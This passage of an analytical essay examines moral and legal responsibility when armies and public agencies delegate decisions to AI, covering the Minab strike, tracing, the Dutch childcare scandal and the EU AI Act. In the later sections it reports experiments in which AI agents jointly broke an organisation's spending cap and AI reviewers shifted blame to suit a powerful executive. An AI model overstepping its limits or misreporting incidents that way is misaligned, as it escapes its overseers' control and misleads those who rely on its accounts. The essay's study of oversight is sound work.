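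AI's part in the strike is much less certain. In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that human intelligence work was to blame. They said the compound was probably on a list that the United States had compiled over decades, and that reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Later reports give AI a larger role. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) names AI-assisted targeting as a contributing factor alongside old intelligence. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In the same article, David Petraeus, a retired general, says he believes a human made the final decision. These accounts can all be true, because people could have left an outdated entry on the list,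 which Maven then recommended and a person approved.

Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reports. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). His claim not to know is plausible because Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, a point that came up in its lawsuits against the Department of Defense, so only the military's records can show what Claude contributed.

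Minab is therefore weak evidence about approval in seconds. If Albergotti's sources are right, reviewers had a day or two. They had no current picture to compare with the old one, so they had little reason to doubt that the site was military. The 1977 Protocol requires planners who are in doubt about a building such as a school to presume that it is civilian, but this offers no protection if nothing in the file raises doubt. Speed may still have contributed, because reviewers with 1,000 targets to confirm are less likely to search for evidence outside the file.

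### Misplaced responsibility

Toni Erskine, who with Jenny Davis warned of institutional atrophy in states, thinks AI also weakens restraint more directly. She starts from what she calls moral agents of restraint, those who can have a duty to hold back in war. They include soldiers, commanders and political leaders, as well as most states and alliances such as NATO, which can deliberate and act collectively. An informal coalition of states does not qualify because it has no decision procedure of its own. Current AI systems don't qualify either, because they cannot reflect on their reasons and act on that reflection.

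People nevertheless tend to treat automated systems as if they acted independently. The engineer Mary Cummings has described a resulting "moral buffer", which lets people distance themselves from their actions. Erskine argues that a commander may then feel that the machine has taken on all or part of the duty of restraint. Because a machine cannot bear any of that duty, whatever part the commander gives up is left to nobody, and there is less restraint overall. She expects the same to happen when governments consult AI about whether to go to war.

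One of her examples is the Super aEgis II, a South Korean robotic gun turret. It can find and track a target by itself, but an operator must enter a password and then give the command to fire. An operator who accepts every target the turret selects still performs both steps, but feels as if they are carrying out instructions.

Erskine also warns against assuming that machines that might one day be moral agents would share our rules of restraint. We find a duty to minimise suffering compelling partly because we know what pain is like, and a machine might not know this.

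The evidence that AI makes people feel released from responsibility is suggestive but limited. One officer who had used Lavender said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." This is close to what Erskine predicts, but the officer was explaining why he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had just lost a friend, and less vengeful killing might be an improvement. In experiments on joint failures by people and AI, observers shifted blame towards the human, so the public may not excuse a commander who blames a machine. But Erskine's claim is about how commanders see themselves.

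Governments can disown an attack without blaming AI. President Trump said of Minab that "mistakes are made", and did not mention a machine. According to Albergotti, critics were the ones eager to blame AI. If they were wrong about its role, they also misplaced responsibility, by drawing attention away from the people who kept the list.

### The case that command responsibility is unchanged

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler argues that AI creates no gap in accountability unless institutions allow one. He compares a commander who uses AI to a ship's captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship collides with another. The navy relieves her of command because she is responsible for what happens in her absence. In Filler's view, leaders lose their posts when they fail to "build organizations capable of acting responsibly without constant supervision". A commander exercises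 judgment by setting what a system may attack, where and under what limits. When the system acts within those limits, she has delegated the execution but remains responsible for it.

Filler and Erskine agree more than this suggests. Filler cites Erskine's work and warns that layers of computation can serve as a "moral car wash" for leaders who want to feel that a killing was technically authorised. Both can be right, because he is writing about who is responsible and she is writing about who feels responsible.

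The comparison with the captain is limited because the strict answerability that Filler admires comes from the navy's own rules. An army would have to choose to apply it to whoever set the pace of strikes or left the list unchecked. In international criminal law, command responsibility makes commanders liable if they knew or should have known about subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A program cannot commit a crime, and an honest mistake based on bad data may not be one.

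Filler also argues that refusing AI can be wrong. A commander might keep a human process because it is more predictable and reliable, even though a more precise AI system is available under strict limits. Filler thinks she would then be accepting avoidable harm, even if the AI system is less proven. He argues from principle, not casualty figures, but Minab gives his argument some support. Software that compares satellite pictures can detect small changes, and Albergotti thinks a closer look at the pictures, or even an internet search, could have prevented the strike. Reviewers could have requested such a comparison if they had noticed an anomaly, though it is unclear whether anyone did. Running the comparison on every target, not just those that raise suspicion, would be a good use of AI.

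Purely human judgment under pressure also has a grim record. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

Better information can save civilians, but that depends on what an army asks its software to do. Larry Lewis, who advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm and so don't get them. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing tasks can speed up this type of error.

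Greater accuracy can also come with more civilian deaths. Suppose an army without AI strikes 50 targets a day and 2% of them are civilian, which is one a day. With AI the error rate falls to 1%, but the army now strikes 1,000 targets a day, so it hits ten civilian ones. If it would have struck the same 1,000 targets without AI, only more slowly, AI halves the total from 20 to 10. Filler's argument is therefore strong only where AI replaces strikes that would have happened anyway.

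### Which capacities speed damages

Speed does little harm to some of the capacities that make a state fit for blame. Consistency may even improve, since everyone who uses Maven sees the same live map, whereas separate offices might once have kept their own lists. Leaders also keep control, because they set the goals and the pace and could have chosen a slower one. Soldiers still understand why bombing a school is wrong. On Storrs-Fox's view, it is enough that the state could have applied that understanding, so it cannot use a shortage of time that it created as an excuse.

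Speed harms collective deliberation most directly, because analysts who disagree about a building need time to show each other why. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of Palantir's platform can already run with a human approving a target and the system doing the rest. In trials, a soldier gave that approval on a phone or tablet. Automation removes handovers where a message could get lost, as the note about Minab did, but where somebody could also have objected.

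Speed also narrows receptivity, because a reviewer with 20 seconds can respond to a warning in the file but can't search for one elsewhere. Software can partly compensate if it searches connected databases for contrary evidence and shows it to the reviewer.

Faster targeting also weakens an army's ability to correct itself, because it makes more strikes before it discovers an error. Suppose an army needs a week to discover that part of its target list is out of date. At 50 strikes a day it will have made 350 by then, and at 1,000 a day, 7,000. In the Iran war, American and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets after a month, and the investigators' findings on Minab did not reach Central Command until April. But signs of outdated intelligence had emerged within a week of the Minab strike, so Central Command could have rechecked similar entries on its list before the findings arrived. Whether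 it did is one of the most important things the unpublished findings could reveal.

An approval that takes seconds can still be a real decision. If an army's procedure is to attack once an officer approves, the attack is the army's decision, however quick the approval. The officer has also made a decision if some reasons would have led them to refuse in the time available. An army could test this in an exercise by hiding 20 schools and clinics among 1,000 proposed targets. If officers who take 30 seconds over each target reject 19 of the 20, they are making decisions. If they reject only one, the army should find out whether they had too little time or the files gave them no reason to doubt the targets, because more time would solve only the first problem.

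## Whether delegation can release an organisation from its duties

An army that gives its officers 30 seconds per target cannot use lack of time as an excuse, because it chose the pace. An organisation's excuse is harder to reject when it has lost the ability to check and correct its decisions. Suppose Ana's housing office hands all seven steps of a claim to an AI agent, and over the years its caseworkers leave. The agent then wrongly refuses a claim from a tenant called Petra, who loses her flat. Nobody at the office can tell whether the refusal was wrong, find out what caused it, or reverse it.

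The office now seems unfit for blame by List's three conditions, since it can't judge its choices, lacks the information to judge them, and doesn't control them. Storrs-Fox would reach the same verdict because no human had a suitable role in the refusal. Many philosophers also hold that nobody has a duty to do what they can't. If they are right, the office didn't even owe Petra a proper assessment, and an organisation could shrink its duties by hollowing itself out.

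That can't be right as it stands. A tenant who gambles away the rent can't pay on the first of the month but still owes the money, so it must matter how the inability came about.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

The usual reply, called tracing, compares the office to a drunk driver, whom we blame for a crash because he chose to start drinking and could have foreseen the danger. Similarly, the housing office had competent caseworkers when it signed the contract for the AI agent, so we can trace its blame for what happened to Petra back to that decision.

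Gong (2025) proposes a version of tracing for cases in which nobody seems responsible. In this version, blame should fall mainly on people who voluntarily used their control in a way that left the later situation uncontrolled, and who expected to benefit personally. Gong holds that, in theory, every responsibility gap contains at least one such person. The proposal works well for an owner who replaces staff to increase profits, but less well for a public office, where the manager who signed the contract may have gained nothing from it.

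Tracing is most convincing when an agent that still exists made one decision with foreseeable results, but organisations often lose their capacities in other ways.

The loss may be gradual. Suppose the office began with 20 caseworkers, each working 1,500 hours a year, or three hours for each of its 10,000 claims. It then cut two posts a year for nine years. Each year's cut took 18 minutes from every claim, and each time new software did the missing work at least as well. The last two caseworkers had 18 minutes per claim, too little to investigate anything unusual, and then they retired. No single cut is comparable to the drink at eight o'clock. A director who served for two of those years could fairly say that the office was still working when she left. The office was there throughout and had the staffing records, so it could have noticed the trend. But it is at fault for not looking only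 if it had a duty to look, and tracing doesn't explain where that duty comes from.

The loss may also be unforeseen. The philosopher Manuel Vargas raised this objection in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005). He imagined Jeff, who set out as a teenager to become a jerk so that he would be popular, and who as a result is now a manager who is rude to the employees he is laying off. The teenage Jeff could hardly have foreseen that he would one day lay people off. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that Jeff is still responsible, because he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly.

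Their reply applies well to organisations. An office that bought a scoring program in 2015 may not have predicted which skills its staff would lose, but anyone could have predicted that people get worse at a task they stop doing. Since Robodebt and the study of Polish colonoscopies, organisations have even less excuse for being surprised. The reply has limits, though, because almost any purchase could foreseeably lead to some harm.

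Finally, an organisation may inherit the loss, but only if it is a new agent. An office with a new director is the same agent as before, so the director inherits its problems but the office doesn't. Suppose the government abolishes the housing office and creates a regional agency, which takes over the claims and the software but has never employed a caseworker. The agency gave nothing up, so we can't blame it for an earlier choice, though we can blame the government for setting it up this way. If a company had instead bought a bankrupt rival's software and customers, the agent that made the bad choices might no longer exist. Even so, it would be wrong for the new agency or the company to keep deciding people's cases with no means of answering for the results.

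### A duty to stay fit

An organisation with power over people plausibly has a standing duty to remain fit to be held responsible for how it uses that power. A fire station has a similar duty to have someone on every shift who can drive the engine. If there is nobody one night, we can criticise the station without finding the past decision that caused this, because the duty applies every night. The office in the first example broke its duty when its caseworkers no longer had time to investigate. The duty would also have required the office to test periodically whether staff could still assess a claim, so that it could detect losses of ability that nobody had predicted. The regional agency acquired the duty on the day it took over the claims.

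The philosopher Stephanie Collins's work on group duties offers a basis for this idea. In *Group Duties* (2019) she argues that only groups with a decision procedure of their own can bear duties, so a crowd on a beach can't, even if its members could save a drowning swimmer by working together. But in a 2013 article she argued that members of such a crowd can each have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that could act. If people can owe it to a stranger to form a group that can bear duties, it is hard to see why an existing group of that kind should be free to destroy its own capacities while it keeps its power.

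The last clause matters because organisations often give up capacities without wronging anyone. Chez Louis may forget how to make almond slices once it has stopped selling them. The housing office could close the rent supplement scheme, if the law allowed, or transfer it to a body with trained staff. But it may not keep deciding who can afford their rent after losing the ability to answer to those people.

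An office that has lost all moral understanding can't owe anything, including its own repair, so the duty fails where it is most needed. The office must therefore act on the duty while it is still fit to bear it. After that, the burden falls on people. Collins holds that members have duties to use their roles to help their group do what it should, and the office's director, its funders and the legislature would have such duties here. Because an organisation can lose the capacity to bear the duty, somebody outside should also check organisations before they reach that point.

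List proposes licensing organisations to operate in high-stakes settings only if they can show that they are fit to be held responsible. Regulators could also require them to hold enough money or insurance to pay fines and compensation. List proposes a parallel rule for autonomous AI systems, which society would permit in such settings only if the systems were fit to be held responsible or legal representatives took over the responsibility in full. He wants to stop anyone from escaping liability by claiming that "the algorithm did it".

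An office could gradually lose the ability to answer for its decisions after it was licensed, so regulators would have to renew the licence periodically. They should test how the office handles cases as well as what its policies say, because an office with an excellent written complaints policy but no caseworkers should not pass. An inspector might pick 30 refusals from the past year and give the office a week to explain each one, name someone who could have reversed it, and find out whether any fault in it had affected other claimants.

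The rule about legal representatives is riskier. A representative with money but no influence over the system can compensate Petra but can't tell her what went wrong or prevent it from happening again. List also discusses strict liability, under which an owner pays for any harm the system does, even if the owner is not at fault. This would give the office a financial reason to take care, but the office might treat wrongful refusals as a running cost. He also describes a recorder like those on aircraft, which logs what a system was doing so that investigators can reconstruct an accident, though this would help only if someone were still competent to read the log.

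### When an organisation can do more

If losing a capacity seems to reduce what an organisation owes, gaining one should increase it. Suppose the housing office once had staff to recheck only 200 of its 10,000 decisions a year. Nobody could fairly blame it for failing to find every mistake among the rest. Now a language model can reread every file for €1,000 and pick out 400 doubtful refusals, which caseworkers could review in about 133 hours at 20 minutes each. If the office can afford this and doesn't do it, it no longer has an excuse for many of the errors it misses.

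A US federal appeals court faced this question in 1932. Two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, had lost their barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast in 1928 after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held these owners liable. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an entire industry may be too slow to adopt a cheap and plainly useful device.

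The same reasoning applies to war. Article 57's duty to do everything "feasible" to verify a target requires more of an army that can compare old and new satellite pictures of every site on its list than of one that can't.

Being able to check something doesn't always create a duty to check it. Rereading everyone's bank records might uncover mistakes but would also intrude on people who had done nothing wrong, which was part of the objection to Smart Check in Amsterdam. Organisations also tend to use new powers in one direction, as when Robodebt used tax records to look for people who had received too much. An agency that can search every file for overpayments can usually search the same files for underpayments, so it can hardly argue that only the first search is practicable.

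### A gap, an abundance or many hands

Even if the housing office still owes Petra something, its staff, managers and suppliers may each deny blame for her eviction. Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong in such cases.

In 2004, Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap for learning machines. He argued that people can't be responsible for behaviour they are in principle unable to predict. The supplier's engineers didn't program the refusal, and the office couldn't have foreseen it. If the system can't be guilty either, nobody is. Matthias thought society would have to accept this gap or stop using such machines, and he didn't consider stopping realistic.

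List accepts that gaps are possible but doubts that unpredictability alone excuses anyone, and he seems right. A zoo needs a fence because it can't predict when a tiger will attack. The office knew that its system would make some mistakes it couldn't foresee, so it should have provided a way to find and reverse them.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that there are too many responsible parties rather than too few. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be wrong to blame the driver, but it would also be callous of him to call the death bad luck and drive on. He owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. It applies to anyone who caused or helped to cause a type of harm they had an obligation to guard against, even if they were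 not at fault.

Kiener defends this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you promised to take your children to the beach today and can't, your reason for going remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. A driver has a reason to keep pedestrians safe, and once he has failed, answering to the family is part of the next best thing.

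Many people meet Kiener's two conditions when an AI system does harm. He imagines a self-driving car that crashes because its software mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up, and because its owner has fitted tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither fault would have caused the crash alone, but the engineer and the owner both have to answer for it, and the engineer's share doesn't cancel the owner's. In Petra's case, the supplier, the manager who bought the system and the official who approved its settings might all owe her an answer. Kiener sees a practical dilemma, because calling everyone to account isn't feasible but picking out a few would be arbitrary.

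The dilemma has a fairly good solution when an organisation does the harm. The refusal was the housing office's own decision, because its routine let the system's output settle the matter. Petra therefore has a reason to start with the office, which can then pursue its supplier or discipline its managers.

Kiener's account also helps with the puzzle about capacity. An office with no caseworkers may be unable to explain the refusal, but it still owes Petra an explanation, much as the gambler still owes the rent. Kiener allows short answers, so the lorry driver may only need to say "I did my best, but I failed." The office can't honestly say even that if it never checked its system.

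Some will object that being answerable is not the same as being to blame, so the original gap remains. Kiener replies that once people reliably answer for harms, it is unclear why we should also need someone to blame, unless their answers reveal a fault. This reply may satisfy the family of someone who died in a true accident. It is less convincing when an organisation saved money by cutting the staff who would have prevented the harm, because the people it wronged have reason to condemn that choice, not just to hear it explained.

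Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that AI raises no new type of responsibility gap. If we look for responsible individuals, we face the problem of many hands, Dennis Thompson's term for the difficulty of finding anyone to hold responsible when many people contributed to an outcome. The alternative is to accept that collective agents can be responsible. The *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster raised both possibilities long before learning machines became a concern.

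An experiment with AI agents supports this diagnosis in part. In *EAIR* (2026), agents working for a simulated organisation could each approve payments up to their own limit, while the organisation also had an overall spending cap. Together they broke the cap in 47 of 60 trials, although each could stay within its own limit. Under more pressure to perform, they made larger payments and checked the payment history less often. Human departments overspend in the same way, and in both cases someone, or some program, has to watch the total. But an auditor who finds that 12 human clerks caused the overspending can at least ask whether one of them should have spoken up. If the clerks are AI agents that can't bear blame, the auditor has to question whoever designed the procedure instead.

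Language models also spread the problem of many hands across more organisations. *No One to Blame* (2026), an analysis of how accountability for AI breaks down, distinguishes the dilution of responsibility among teams and levels within an organisation from gaps between the companies that supply a system and those that use it. To address this problem in organisations that use language models, Mihaela Constantinescu and Muel Kaptein (2025) recommend charting which individuals and organisations are responsible at each stage of a model's life, and how they affect one another within and across levels. Such a chart would show the housing office whether anyone was supposed to check what happened after the supplier updated its model, but that person would still need time to do it.

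The three diagnoses suggest different remedies, but the many-hands view is the most useful starting point for organisations. In the ferry disaster, MiDAS and Robodebt, investigators could identify both people who had made mistakes and a procedure that let those mistakes through. Matthias's gap may be real when a careful organisation's system fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, but none of the failures described so far was of that kind.

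### The moral crumple zone

Blame that belongs to many people can also fall on one person who deserves little of it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its owners, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

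A crash in Arizona shows how hard such cases can be to judge. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. According to American safety investigators, the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and the investigators named her distraction as the probable cause. They also faulted Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

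Vasquez was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job. But Uber had her do this alone for hours at a time, a task people are known to do badly, and only she faced criminal punishment. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* treats this as a failure of liability law distinct from cases where the law finds nobody liable. The law sometimes finds the wrong party liable, and the nearest human operator is a likely candidate.

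Operators may lose out even when nothing goes wrong. An article on AIhub argues that they continually make small corrections that prevent most failures, while the AI system gets the credit for being reliable. If a caseworker quietly fixes 30 bad AI drafts a week, her manager may see only that the system works and conclude that she is no longer needed.

Powerful people can also influence who gets blamed. In another of the *EAIR* experiments, AI reviewers examined an incident after someone had made a claim about its cause. They wrongly blamed an outside supplier in 1.7% of trials when the claim came from an intern and in 20% when the same claim came from a vice-president with power. Human reviewers defer to their superiors too, so this doesn't prove that AI makes matters worse. But an organisation that uses AI to investigate its own failures can't assume the software is more independent than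 its staff.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits case shows that a state can remain bound by its duties after its procedures have failed almost completely. From about 2005 until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits. It treated small errors as grounds to reclaim the whole benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 in a year but could not prove she had paid a few hundred euros of her own contribution might have to repay the full €10,000. Families lost their homes and jobs, and some parents lost custody of their children.

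From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model, which learned from past cases, to choose applications for closer inspection. For part of that time, one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that officials who reviewed the flagged applications were not told why the model had given them high scores. This made it hard for the officials to disagree with the model. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that the tax authority had used nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way, and later fined it €2.75 million.

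The model explains only part of the scandal. It helped decide which files officials opened, but the ruinous demands came from a harsh reading of the law, which people had adopted and the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. Officials also investigated whole childcare agencies for fraud and stopped payments to hundreds of parents at once. Without the model, the authority would still have ruined many families, though probably a different set of them.

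The authority had an early chance to correct itself in 2017, when one of its legal advisers, Sandra Palmen, wrote a memo concluding that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. That December a parliamentary committee reported an "unprecedented injustice" and criticised ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, and his cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

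The resignation was a mild punishment. The cabinet stayed on as caretaker, Rutte's party won the election in March, and he led the next government. More importantly, the state's debt to the parents did not depend on who was in office. The government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, and successive cabinets have continued the repair. By 2025 about 70,000 parents had applied, and the state had recognised around 40,000 as victims. Palmen herself became the minister in charge of the repair in December 2024. The work was due to continue beyond 2026, largely because many parents had lost far more than €30,000 and each case needed its own assessment.

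Tracing works well here, because the state had the information and ignored warnings while it could still act on them. The slow repair also shows why staying fit is easier than becoming fit again. To put things right, the state needed people who could read a family's file, listen to the parents and judge what they had lost. Its procedure for reclaiming money had done without these capacities, so the state had to build them up while the families waited.

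### What the law requires

European law already restricts some delegation. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the rule at issue in the SCHUFA case, limits fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under European regulators' guidance, adding a token human reviewer doesn't take a decision outside the rule, because the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

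The EU's AI Act will add duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential benefits. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor how the system works, and keep its logs for at least six months.

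These duties were due to apply to benefits systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards for complying with the Act were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

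Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has delayed those demands without fixing them. Someone who thinks the Act demands too little could also object to the delay, since Petra's housing office now has another 16 months before it must give anyone the authority to overrule its system.

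The Act's definition of AI leaves out programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. MiDAS, Robodebt and the averaging rule that refused Ana would probably all fall outside it, although simple rules did as much damage as any learned model. Article 22 of the GDPR does cover fully automated decisions made under such rules. The Act also exempts purely military systems.

### Whether human oversight works

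Both laws rely heavily on people to check a system's output. Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, examined 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, as experiments on automation bias suggest. He also argued that the policies do harm by making flawed systems seem safe for governments to adopt, and by letting agencies and suppliers shift the blame for failures onto front-line staff. A legal requirement for oversight can therefore create what Elish calls a crumple zone.

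Newer evidence mostly supports Green. In 2025 Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. The training that Article 26 requires might improve on this, but that would need to be shown.

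The number of decisions can also prevent proper review. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that once AI agents produce decisions faster than people can check them, nobody both authorises a decision and understands it. Suppose the housing office's two reviewers have 3,000 working hours a year between them, enough to spend 18 minutes on each of 10,000 claims. If the AI agent also begins to adjust payments every month and makes 100,000 decisions a year, they have less than two minutes for each. According to the paper, better models and tools may raise the volume at which this happens but can't remove the problem. The organisation has to slow its decisions down, make someone answerable for whole batches of them, or accept the system's autonomy and the liability that comes with it.

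This argument rests on reasoning rather than measurement, and it is strongest against laws that expect a person to understand every decision. An organisation can still be responsible for a refusal that nobody read if the claimant can quickly reach someone able to reverse it. Constantinescu (2025) makes a related distinction in *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?*, which discusses AI avatars, digital stand-ins for real people. She separates control over a process from control over its outcome, and argues that people often give up the first to gain more of the second. She thinks a person can still be responsible for what an avatar does under conditions that include a right to veto its actions. The housing office might likewise let software handle the process if it kept a veto it could use in time.

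Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives should then be able to review and reject the plan. This suits a duty to stay fit much better than a rule that merely puts a person in the procedure, because the agency has to show that its own oversight works. It could test this with little effort. An army could hide schools among the proposed targets it gives its reviewers, and the housing office could likewise slip 50 refusals that it knows to be wrong into its reviewers' ordinary work. If the reviewers caught only five, the office should not be allowed to present their signatures as a safeguard.
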